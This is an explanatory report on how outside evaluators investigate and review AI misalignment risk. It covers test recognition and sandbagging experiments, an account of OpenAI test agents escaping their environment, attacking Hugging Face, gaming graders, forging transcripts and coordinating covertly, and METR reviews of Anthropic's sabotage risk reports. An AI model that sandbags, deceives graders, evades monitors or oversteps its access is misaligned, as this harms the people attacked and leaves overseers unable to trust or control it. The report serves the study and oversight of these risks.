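Even when an evaluator has plenty of time, a model may detect that it is being tested. It may then behave better than it otherwise would, which makes it look safer than it is, or deliberately do badly, known as sandbagging, which makes it look less capable than it is. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in an open statement that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where models believe they are unobserved.

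Test environments can contain clues that their designers overlooked. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some intermediate versions of the model worked out from the name of a setting in the test software that only one would. OpenAI has retired the test, partly for this reason.

OpenAI also checked whether it would notice Astra sandbagging. It told the model to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide what it was doing, a monitoring program that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, whereas it had caught nearly all of those made by GPT-5.6 Sol. The program caught none of Astra's deliberate mistakes on a programming test. OpenAI concluded that it probably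 couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

Astra did this on instruction, so the experiment gives no evidence that it sandbags of its own accord. Just telling it that a monitor was reading its reasoning didn't make it hide its sandbagging. But in another experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system and mentioned that a monitor would see only its written reasoning. Astra then wrote much less reasoning, though it hadn't been told to hide anything, and the monitor missed more of the attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught them all.

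OpenAI measures how often a model thinks about graders and monitors by looking for such thoughts in its written reasoning. This misses cases where the model recognises a test without writing that down. AISI's result makes this more worrying, because a model that can do half an hour's mathematics without written reasoning may well be able to notice a test without it too. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a caution to its system card that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

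Test recognition doesn't cast doubt on Astra's record virology score, because a model can deliberately score below its ability but not above it. The reassuring results are more open to doubt. Astra's lower score on specialist knowledge could in principle be sandbagging, although a real weakness is the simpler explanation. A model that refuses every dangerous request in a test might also refuse fewer of them from customers.

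Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, is less pessimistic than Selsam. He told NPR there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of any long-term goal beyond the task. But he said it's very difficult to make test results informative about untested settings.

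## The Hugging Face incident: outsiders investigate a failure at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing some of its models for hacking ability when they left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, and eight days later it agreed to let three outsiders investigate how the models had behaved. These investigators had to reconstruct past events from records that OpenAI held, whereas SecureBio could put its own questions to a model.

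Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents, or running copies of the models, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most seem to have been looking for clues about how OpenAI would score their test, so that they could make cheating look legitimate. The investigators also searched for agents that had tried to warn a human and found none, though three to six had briefly considered it.

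Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research. Another version of the report by Wijk and colleagues describes Greenblatt as contracting with METR, so the presence of both organisations' names on the report doesn't mean that two separate teams checked each other's work.

### What METR had proposed

On July 28, the day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating incidents in which AI agents act against people's intentions. METR wants companies to log all such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least closely reviewing it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

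Under the proposal, investigators would first establish what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they deceived people, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, such as a training run that rewarded similar behaviour, and judge whether the company's planned fixes would remove it. The table compares the access METR asked for with what OpenAI provided.

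| METR's proposal | The OpenAI investigation |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Training was out of scope |
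| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

METR had also said that a narrower first investigation could give the public the basic facts sooner. The OpenAI investigation was narrow in this way, and its title includes the word "brief".

### Seven questions and eighteen days

Under METR's usual policy, the investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but the company gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free model usage to analyse the records.

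The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself, ExploitGym, had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI added the last question. It was a fair question, because ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the way the instructions require, and an agent with an impossible task has more reason to look for a way to cheat. But it also directed attention towards a test that other people had built, while questions about OpenAI's own conduct were excluded.

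The outside investigation didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the full extent of the break-in, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. The investigators also couldn't examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

OpenAI also chose the dates, June 26 to July 13. It told the investigators that a model first gained administrator access to an internal software store on June 26, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on July 13. The investigators' records supported the end date for attacks on Hugging Face, but checking the start date was out of scope. In practice they studied about a week, because virtually all their data came from July 7 or later. They saw only one transcript from before July 6, which they had to request.

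Much happened outside those dates. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents began leaving one another unauthorised messages on May 12. After July 13, they turned back to OpenAI's own network, and by July 19 they had administrator control of a research cluster.

### Checking for missing records

The investigators' two main sources were about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded each agent's actions and unedited written reasoning, and a copy of the message board the agents had improvised. The copy contained about 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files, but Wijk and colleagues identified about 63,000 ordinary messages.

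The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they used the message board to check whether the transcripts were complete. Complete transcripts should include whoever wrote each message. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the moment each was written. The agent found the exact action for 93 messages, a likely author for six, and no author for one.

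The investigators concluded from this that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. That is a reasonable best guess, but with 99 authors found in a sample of 100, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 94.5% to nearly 100%. Many transcripts also had gaps or ended early, so the investigators estimated that they could read a bit over 90% of the activity.

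This check could reveal a missing author only if that author had posted on the main board. Some agents also communicated elsewhere, for instance by sharing files through an outside service, though the investigators' searches suggested that this made up a small part of all communication. The copy of the board might also have been altered, because OpenAI made it on July 20, after agents had gained enough control to delete messages. The investigators thought deletion unlikely, since the agents had little reason to delete messages and none of the attempts the investigators saw had succeeded.

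Some of the agents under investigation had tampered with the transcripts. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent had made the record show a false result for a command. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious trials of the technique. A fully successful forgery might leave no trace, but the investigators argued, reasonably though not conclusively, that if there had been any, they would have expected to see partly successful ones too.

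### AI agents as readers

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators therefore used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search the records and write up what they found. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators spot-checked what they could.

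The AI readers made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to review the case, it suggested that the first reader might have made the behaviour sound too alarming.

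GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack and made up about 5% of the agents. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them about what the other agents had done, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The number of agents on the board and the order of the main events depend little on an AI reader's judgement, and the order can be compared with OpenAI's and Hugging Face's own timelines. Findings about motives are less secure. The investigators reported that in the cases they saw, agents tampered with their transcripts to fool the automated scorer, not humans. An AI reader charitable to the agents could easily miss exceptions. The investigators also ran searches whose results they had no time to study properly, including one for sophisticated attempts to evade security monitoring.

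### How the findings changed

OpenAI originally offered two days on its premises. It invited the investigators back twice, and they substantially rewrote their report after each return.

| Visit | Records | Findings afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| July 30–31 | About 80 transcripts at first, then about 200 more; the full message board arrived late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | The same records, with more time to decode files and trace messages | A better account of the agents' reasoning, but great uncertainty about how sophisticated their coordination was |
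| August 15–16 | About 1,300 transcripts in all | Large joint projects, agents that directed others, and successful tampering with transcripts |

The investigators had seen the name PHASEONE in many messages and taken it for a stage of some project. On their third visit, they learned from later records that PHASEONE was an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to other agents. A report published after the second visit would have missed one of the main organisers.

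After the first visit, the investigators sent OpenAI a detailed request for broader data. They said they could also go ahead without it if they described the gaps, and OpenAI chose that option because collecting everything would take substantially longer. During the second visit, the investigators checked 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face and found the senders of only three in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and then supplied a far more complete set.

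The measurement probably helped to get the data released. A report saying that its authors had seen less than a third of the activity would have been more embarrassing for OpenAI to publish alongside than one that mentioned "completeness limitations" in general terms.

### Redactions and tone

The agreement guaranteed that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. SecureBio gives developers less power to remove information, since its rules protect unfavourable findings.

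OpenAI could remove material from the report, so the report opens with a statement about redactions. Where OpenAI removed something important, the investigators and OpenAI tried to agree on wording that told readers what kind of information was missing. The investigators say in the opening statement that nothing important was removed without such a notice. Readers can't verify this, but the investigators would have had to change the statement if OpenAI had cut an important finding and refused to let them mention it.

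The marked redactions include details of how the main model was trained and used. OpenAI also limited the published report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The private version had more than 100, so the published report paraphrases some of the others. This makes it harder for outside experts to judge for themselves what the agents meant, the question on which the AI readers were least reliable.

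The investigators' own caution affected the text in ways a redaction notice can't show. In response to OpenAI's comments on drafts, they corrected errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone. In a footnote, they say that METR depends on good relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They say these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. This unusually frank admission gives readers a reason to trust the report's facts more than its praise for OpenAI.

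### OpenAI's account of itself

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, August 26. The report drew on the outside investigation, but the investigators didn't see it before publication and had no mandate to check it.

OpenAI's report covers more events, starting on May 8, and includes several missed warnings. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using the software store as a message board and a route into the network. The staff on call advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary. Yet OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board when the company responded to a more serious alert on July 5. OpenAI restarted the tests on July 7.

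An investigator would want to know why the June 27 finding didn't reach those leaders. June 27 was within the agreed dates, but OpenAI's response was outside the agreed questions, so the three outsiders couldn't investigate it. Some of the most damaging facts about the company's conduct, including the missed warnings that were the main story of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), came from OpenAI itself. It deserves credit for disclosing them, but the public has only what the company chose to disclose.

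The two reports also differ in emphasis on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says a primary driver was the agents' attempts to cheat by looking up solutions online. The outside investigators concluded that most of the agents already had a way to produce the answers and wanted to learn how to fool the check they expected. OpenAI acknowledges this, but discusses it as one reason the agents were so persistent. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would stop an agent looking for them, but not one trying to deceive the grader.

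OpenAI also answered questions that it had kept out of the outside investigation. It traced the unauthorised messages to training in which agents learned to work in teams. It said that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning, which it hadn't applied to these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI had been using what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring, and a known attack is easier to detect than a new one. The company's advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings, but they were working for OpenAI, and the public saw their conclusions only in OpenAI's report.

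### Was it independent?

The New York Times reported that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data from only a single week, according to a letter published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) on September 9. The claim about the single week is nearly right. "Dictated" is a fair description of how the dates were set, but it is less fair for the questions, because six of the seven resembled ones METR had proposed. OpenAI provided much more data as the work went on, although it never widened the scope.

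Within weeks, it became clear that the narrow scope had missed things. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, wrote that researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. Six research groups then reported that the agents had used at least ten other undisclosed sites, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. The posts on the German site were public, so researchers could read them without OpenAI's permission.

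Several OpenAI researchers had similarly told the METR and Redwood investigators that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. The investigators could mention this only in a footnote, because the wider pattern was out of scope. The restriction on questions therefore harmed the public's understanding more than the redactions did.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, made a similar complaint when he opened an inquiry in September. He told OpenAI that the public knew only "what limited information you disclosed to and allowed your partner auditors to investigate", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*.

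The investigators respond to such criticism by saying that OpenAI brought them in while its own staff were still working out what had happened, and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They call this "an excellent precedent". It was excellent compared with earlier practice, since within the agreed week outsiders obtained nearly all the relevant records and could show how they knew they had. But the next company could also conclude that it may choose the questions and still describe the result as independent.

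Future investigators may also have less written reasoning to read. Blumenthal cited a warning by Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, that changes to how GPT-6 Astra reasons could make it harder to detect misbehaviour and to repeat this kind of investigation. Nearly everything the investigators learned about motives came from the agents' written reasoning, and AISI had found that Astra could do far more without writing its reasoning down.

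### Congress and mandatory reporting

Cotra was one of three experts due to brief senators privately on September 16. Two weeks later METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to Hawley's subcommittee. In his written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), he stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done. He urged companies and the government to publish more about incidents, what the most advanced models can do and how well safeguards work, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). Several senators agreed, but the hearing ended without a decision on what to do next. Hawley said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to appear, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*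 (Liu, 2026).

Others wanted legal requirements. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had already argued in July that the incident showed the need for stronger information-sharing requirements. In Tech Policy Press, the consumer group Public Citizen called for mandatory incident reports and independent safety evaluations. It particularly wanted to know what happened after Hugging Face repelled the attack and before OpenAI discovered the agents in its own systems, a period the outside investigation excluded. OpenAI itself asked Congress to require written notice whenever a model gets around security controls, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.

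Under a reporting duty, the government would learn that something had gone wrong, but the company would still write the report. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams therefore proposed a federal body with the staff to investigate serious AI incidents and the power to compel documents and testimony. It could work with outside specialists such as METR. The experts said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined this incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. By September, 42 state attorneys general had opened their own inquiry. They have legal powers that METR lacks, but the two experts doubted that any existing agency had both the mandate and the technical skill for the job.

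### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses software tools in training or tests. Dangerous actions set off an alert to staff. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also isolating its test environments more strictly and training models to stop and report a broken task instead of looking for a way around it.

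It's hard to say how much of this came from the outside investigation. OpenAI says the investigation informed its analysis, but it had strong reasons to make these changes anyway, and the investigators weren't allowed to assess them. Outsiders did get to test one remedy later, OpenAI's internal monitoring system. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system and had found new vulnerabilities.

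## METR and Anthropic's risk reports: judging a claim that risk is low

On October 28, 2025, Anthropic published a written argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. METR published a review of it the same day. METR had to judge a company's reasons for expecting no catastrophe, unlike the investigators at OpenAI, who had started from a break-in that had already happened.

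Anthropic calls such a document a risk report. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for duties the company might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it sets for itself. They concluded that the risk of sabotage was "very low, but not fully negligible". They considered nine ways a model might carry it out, such as poisoning the training data of its successors, hiding a weakness in the company's code, copying itself onto outside computers or skewing decisions in a government that uses it.

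### Cannot, would not, or would be stopped

A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. To cause a catastrophe, it must be able to do the harm, be inclined to try, and get past the people and software monitoring it. A company can therefore establish that the risk is low by showing that any one of these conditions does not hold.

A claim that a model can't do something needs evidence of the model's best performance. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR thought the model might complete many hour-long software tasks with a very expensive set-up, such as running it 1,000 times and taking a vote. METR didn't think this mattered much, because sabotage done this way would be impractical and would need far more ability anyway.

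Anthropic also argued that a scheming model would have little reason to hold back in tests, since a model that looks more capable gets more responsibility and more chances for sabotage. METR disagreed, arguing that a patient model might prefer to mislead researchers about how fast AI is improving and wait for a better opportunity.

Evidence that a model would not try to cause harm is harder to get, because nobody can observe a goal directly. A company can watch the model in tests and in ordinary use, read its written reasoning and examine what its training rewarded. It can also test its auditors by training a model to have a hidden fault and checking whether they find it. Anthropic's researchers had done this, and the auditors found the fault. METR considered the method promising but the evidence weak so far, because the planted faults were broad, common and easy to trigger, and the worry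 is about rare and subtle ones.

The best way to test a claim that somebody would stop the model is to attack the safeguards. METR says that in March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Staff must also act on alerts, and OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym test continue after an alert in June.

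The three reasons are not independent. Suppose each has a one in ten chance of being wrong. If the errors were unrelated, all three would fail only one time in 1,000. But a model that is good at recognising tests and hiding its intentions can use the same skill to look incapable, look well behaved and evade a monitor. The chance that all three fail might then be closer to one in ten. If a model is too weak to hide anything, the other two reasons are much easier to believe.

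Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its misalignment argument into eight claims. In the 2025 pilot, the company could say that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex work in general. In the 2026 report, it made the narrower claim that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harm without anyone noticing). It considered severe, undetected misalignment across everything a model does "very unlikely", but thought its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model did have such misalignment. In the worst case, the company therefore relied mainly on the model's limits and on its own belief that the model wasn't misaligned.

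Anthropic listed the main ways it could be wrong, including that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed. It also had Claude review the assessment. This review may catch errors in the reasoning, but it gives little reassurance to someone who doubts Claude's intentions.

### How METR checked the pilot report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. Much of the evidence was public, including test results, observations of the models in use and descriptions of safeguards. Anthropic also gave METR the unredacted report, a critical review by one of its internal teams, sample data from earlier behaviour tests, and internal evidence that Opus 4 had not crossed the company's threshold for dangerous autonomy. Anthropic let METR talk to Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, about an early version of the model.

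METR couldn't inspect the training process, so it listed ten assumptions its judgement depended on, which it calls an assurance checklist, and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. Another was that no version of the model had deliberately done badly on a test. Anthropic filled in the checklist, but METR couldn't publish the answers, so readers don't know which assumptions the company confirmed.

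To catch false answers, METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen what Anthropic had written. Anthropic called for volunteers on its internal chat system and allowed METR to contact them and other staff privately. By publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose account contained no substantial inconsistencies with the company's answers. The method is good, but a single interview is a very small test of it. An employee can also answer sincerely without knowing what another team did.

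The written follow-up questions were more useful. Anthropic had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model penalized for suspicious reasoning may learn to stop writing it down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR later attributed the first answer to internal miscommunication.

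METR could not check some of Anthropic's answers. The company's argument relied partly on continuity, the idea that Opus 4 was too small a step up in size from earlier models to be likely to have startling new abilities. Anthropic shared its estimate of the increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in method, but METR could not verify the estimate directly.

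METR also judged Anthropic's redactions, which required access to both versions of the report. It found that they were small, that the public version marked all of them, and that each fitted one of Anthropic's two stated reasons, preventing misuse and protecting commercial secrets. METR's own conclusion relied on redacted material about the differences between models, so it asked Anthropic to summarise that material, and Anthropic did. Anthropic also had the right to review METR's text before publication, and made no changes.

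### What METR accepted and disputed

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from both models was low, and that each of the nine routes contributed little to it. It also agreed that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, but only "mostly" agreed that the model couldn't hide its reasoning and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

The main disagreement was about misbehaviour that needs no planning. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4 couldn't carry out a complicated deception without writing out its thoughts, which somebody would notice. METR accepted this but pointed out that keeping quiet about a goal might not be complicated, since training could make it almost instinctive. Recognising a test might be just as easy. If so, the model could pass the behaviour tests that Anthropic relied heavily on without leaving any trace that it had recognised them as tests.

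Anthropic had some evidence that the model was not learning to conceal its cheating. During training, Anthropic had penalised the model when it was caught cheating on tasks. The cheating Anthropic could detect in the model's code then fell at the same rate as mentions of cheating in the model's reasoning. Anthropic argued that the mentions should have fallen faster if the model had been learning to conceal its cheating. METR replied that the comparison proves little because nobody knows what rates to expect from a model that is learning to hide things, which seems right.

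METR's other serious complaint was that Anthropic had not explained how it decided that the actions needed to sabotage safety research or poison training data were too complex for Opus 4. How hard these actions are depends on the company's precautions, and without any precautions, a 2025 model might conceivably be able to carry them out.

None of this changed METR's conclusion, because it considered Opus 4 too limited to do much harm whatever its inclinations. But the review did lead Anthropic to fix many of the problems in its report. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed three and nine, some of which were new.

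When METR announced the review, it said that it had to take many of Anthropic's answers in good faith and that the process would not withstand a developer trying to game it. A dishonest company could confirm every item on the checklist, pass along the samples that looked best and indicate which volunteers it preferred. On the chain of thought, it could have repeated its first answer. METR's favourable conclusion about Opus 4 depends on Anthropic's honesty as well as on the evidence. METR expected verification to matter more as models improve.

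### Later reviews and the Frontier Risk Report

METR reviewed Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026. According to METR (2026), Anthropic sent it a version with five passages that are not in the public text and answered more than two dozen questions. The main dispute was again whether the model's ability to recognise tests weakened the evidence that it was well behaved. Because Anthropic revised its report during the process, METR (2026) published a version of its review for each version of the report, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see what the company changed after criticism.

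A second review that spring was less favorable to Anthropic. In February, the company had argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR updated its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to account for Anthropic's planned changes, but still did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

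In all these reviews, Anthropic chose the argument and METR looked for flaws in it. Such a reviewer can easily miss a danger that the company never thought of. METR therefore also wanted outsiders to make their own assessment of the risk, and tried this in its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. METR assessed the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16. It was particularly interested in "rogue deployments", in which agents operate without the company's permission or control.

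METR called the exercise a pilot. It said the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except what the report pointed out. In June, METR (2026) told its supporters that the breadth of the work had let it put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats it had needed before. It considered periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising than the usual assessment of a single model at release.

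Agents at OpenAI, one of the four companies, began leaving one another unauthorised messages on May 12, a week before METR published. This shows how quickly such a finding can become outdated, though not that METR was wrong about February and March.

### The review of October 20, 2026

Anthropic's August report covered the models the company had on July 15, 2026, including one called Model 2 that it had no plans to release. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

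Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, under terms that predated the ones giving METR near-employee access that autumn. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any text, but did neither. Its comments led only to small changes in wording and method.

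METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also was not confident that the methods in use would detect a higher risk if there were one.

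The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A year earlier, METR had been able to tell readers that the redactions concealed little of importance. This time, a careful reader of the public report would have had too much confidence in the monitoring, and could have learned otherwise only from METR.

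In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi points to other disclosures in the August report that bear on the same question. Anthropic had exposed a good deal of its models' written reasoning to grading during training, which makes that reasoning weaker evidence. In one instance it had also run unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, which shows that monitoring can't prevent harm from agents it doesn't cover.

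### Accepting the conclusion but not the argument

A reviewer can agree with a report's conclusion and still call its argument far from adequate, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. For example, a landlord might say that a building won't burn down because the alarms work and the tenants are careful. An inspector who finds the alarms broken and knows nothing about the tenants could still agree that the building won't burn down if it is made of concrete.

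The same reasoning works with numbers. A misaligned model causes a catastrophe only if it is able to, tries and isn't stopped. The chance of a catastrophe is therefore the chance that the model is able to cause one, times the chance that it tries if it is able, times the chance that it isn't stopped if it is able and tries. The figures below are invented for illustration. The company and the reviewer agree about what the model can do but disagree about whether it would try and whether it would be stopped.

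| Who is judging, and which model | Model is able to | It would try | Nobody would stop it | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, current model | 2% | 1% | 10% | 1 in 50,000 |
| Reviewer, current model | 2% | 20% | 50% | 1 in 500 |
| Company, more capable model | 50% | 1% | 10% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Reviewer, more capable model | 50% | 20% | 50% | 1 in 20 |

For the current model, both the company and the reviewer might call the risk low, even though the reviewer's figure is 100 times the company's. For the more capable model, only the company could still do so. The model's intentions and the safeguards are the same in the upper and lower rows, but in the lower rows the model's own incompetence no longer provides protection.

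METR's reason therefore matters more than its agreement. A company can keep and improve good safeguards as its models advance, but it can't keep the models limited while trying to make them more capable. By the time METR published its verdict on the July models, it had already tested a newer one, Claude Opus 5.5. Quoting METR as agreeing that Anthropic's risk is low, without giving the date and the reason, presents a temporary finding as a general endorsement.

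METR's verdicts on automated research have been similarly mixed. Its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### What a clean test record can prove

Testing cannot fully settle whether a model would misbehave, because a finite number of clean runs cannot rule out a low failure rate. Suppose testers run a model 300 times and it never misbehaves. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A higher rate would make the clean record even less likely. At the usual 95% confidence level, the testers can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1%, but not lower ones.

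As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after a series of runs with no failures is 3 divided by the number of runs. The last column of the table applies that limit to a million later uses of the model.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Possible failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

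These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. A limit of 1% may be good enough for an error such as a chatbot getting a date wrong. But even the bottom row isn't obviously reassuring for an act that could contribute to a catastrophe, because a large company's agents can complete millions of runs in a short time.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but often they aren't. If the 300 runs are 30 tasks repeated ten times each, and the model's behaviour depends almost entirely on the task, the testers have learned about as much as they would from 30 runs, and the limit is about 10%.

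It also assumes that testers notice every failure. If a monitor catches only 11% of failures and reports none in 300 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 9%. OpenAI's monitor caught slightly less than 11% of GPT-6 Astra's deliberate mistakes when the model hid them.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during hacking tests, and found three, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). But the search had overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered those tests while assembling transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident among them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. That search found the same four incidents and nothing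 else as serious.

A random sample of 300 from the original 141,000 transcripts would very probably have contained none of the four incidents. The incidents also had a common cause, because they all happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access while a faulty configuration connected it to the real internet. Someone who tested Claude only in correctly configured simulations could have run many tests without seeing the problem.

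The most important limit is that a clean record applies only to conditions like those in the test, however many runs there are. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can put a model in every possible environment, so the company has to use substitutes and study how well they predict behaviour elsewhere. Those predictions can be wrong in unexpected directions. OpenAI found that models which think a lot about how they are being graded obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect a model to behave best when it knows it is being watched. Models that did better on the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests could help to rank models even though their failure rates didn't carry over.

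OpenAI tries to fill the gaps by replaying real conversations with a new model in place of the old one, monitoring its own staff's use of the models, and having AI agents search for situations that bring out bad behaviour. The agents have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task and inventing replacements for lost records without telling the user. Active search is much better than random sampling at finding rare failures. But when it finds nothing, there is no simple formula for the remaining failure rate, because nobody knows how many of the possible situations the agents covered.

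### Should outsiders judge broad risk at all?

One view is that external evaluators should limit themselves to failures they can demonstrate in systems people use, because so little can be proved about rare events. Much of the argument for this view comes from two works that predate Anthropic's risk reports.

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that debates about AI policy too often assume that the products work, when many don't. Some products attempt an impossible task, such as reading criminality from a face, while others have ordinary engineering faults or fail outside the laboratory. They point out that worrying about whether an AI system has the right goals presupposes that it can competently pursue any goal. They would prefer regulators and buyers to ask first whether a product does what its maker says. Lead author Inioluwa Deborah Raji had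 also co-written the follow-up audit of facial analysis software.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that asking whether a model is safe is a badly posed question unless it specifies where and for whom. A model writing a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, because the email's danger depends on the link attached to it and the person who receives it. They want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, for example in email filters.

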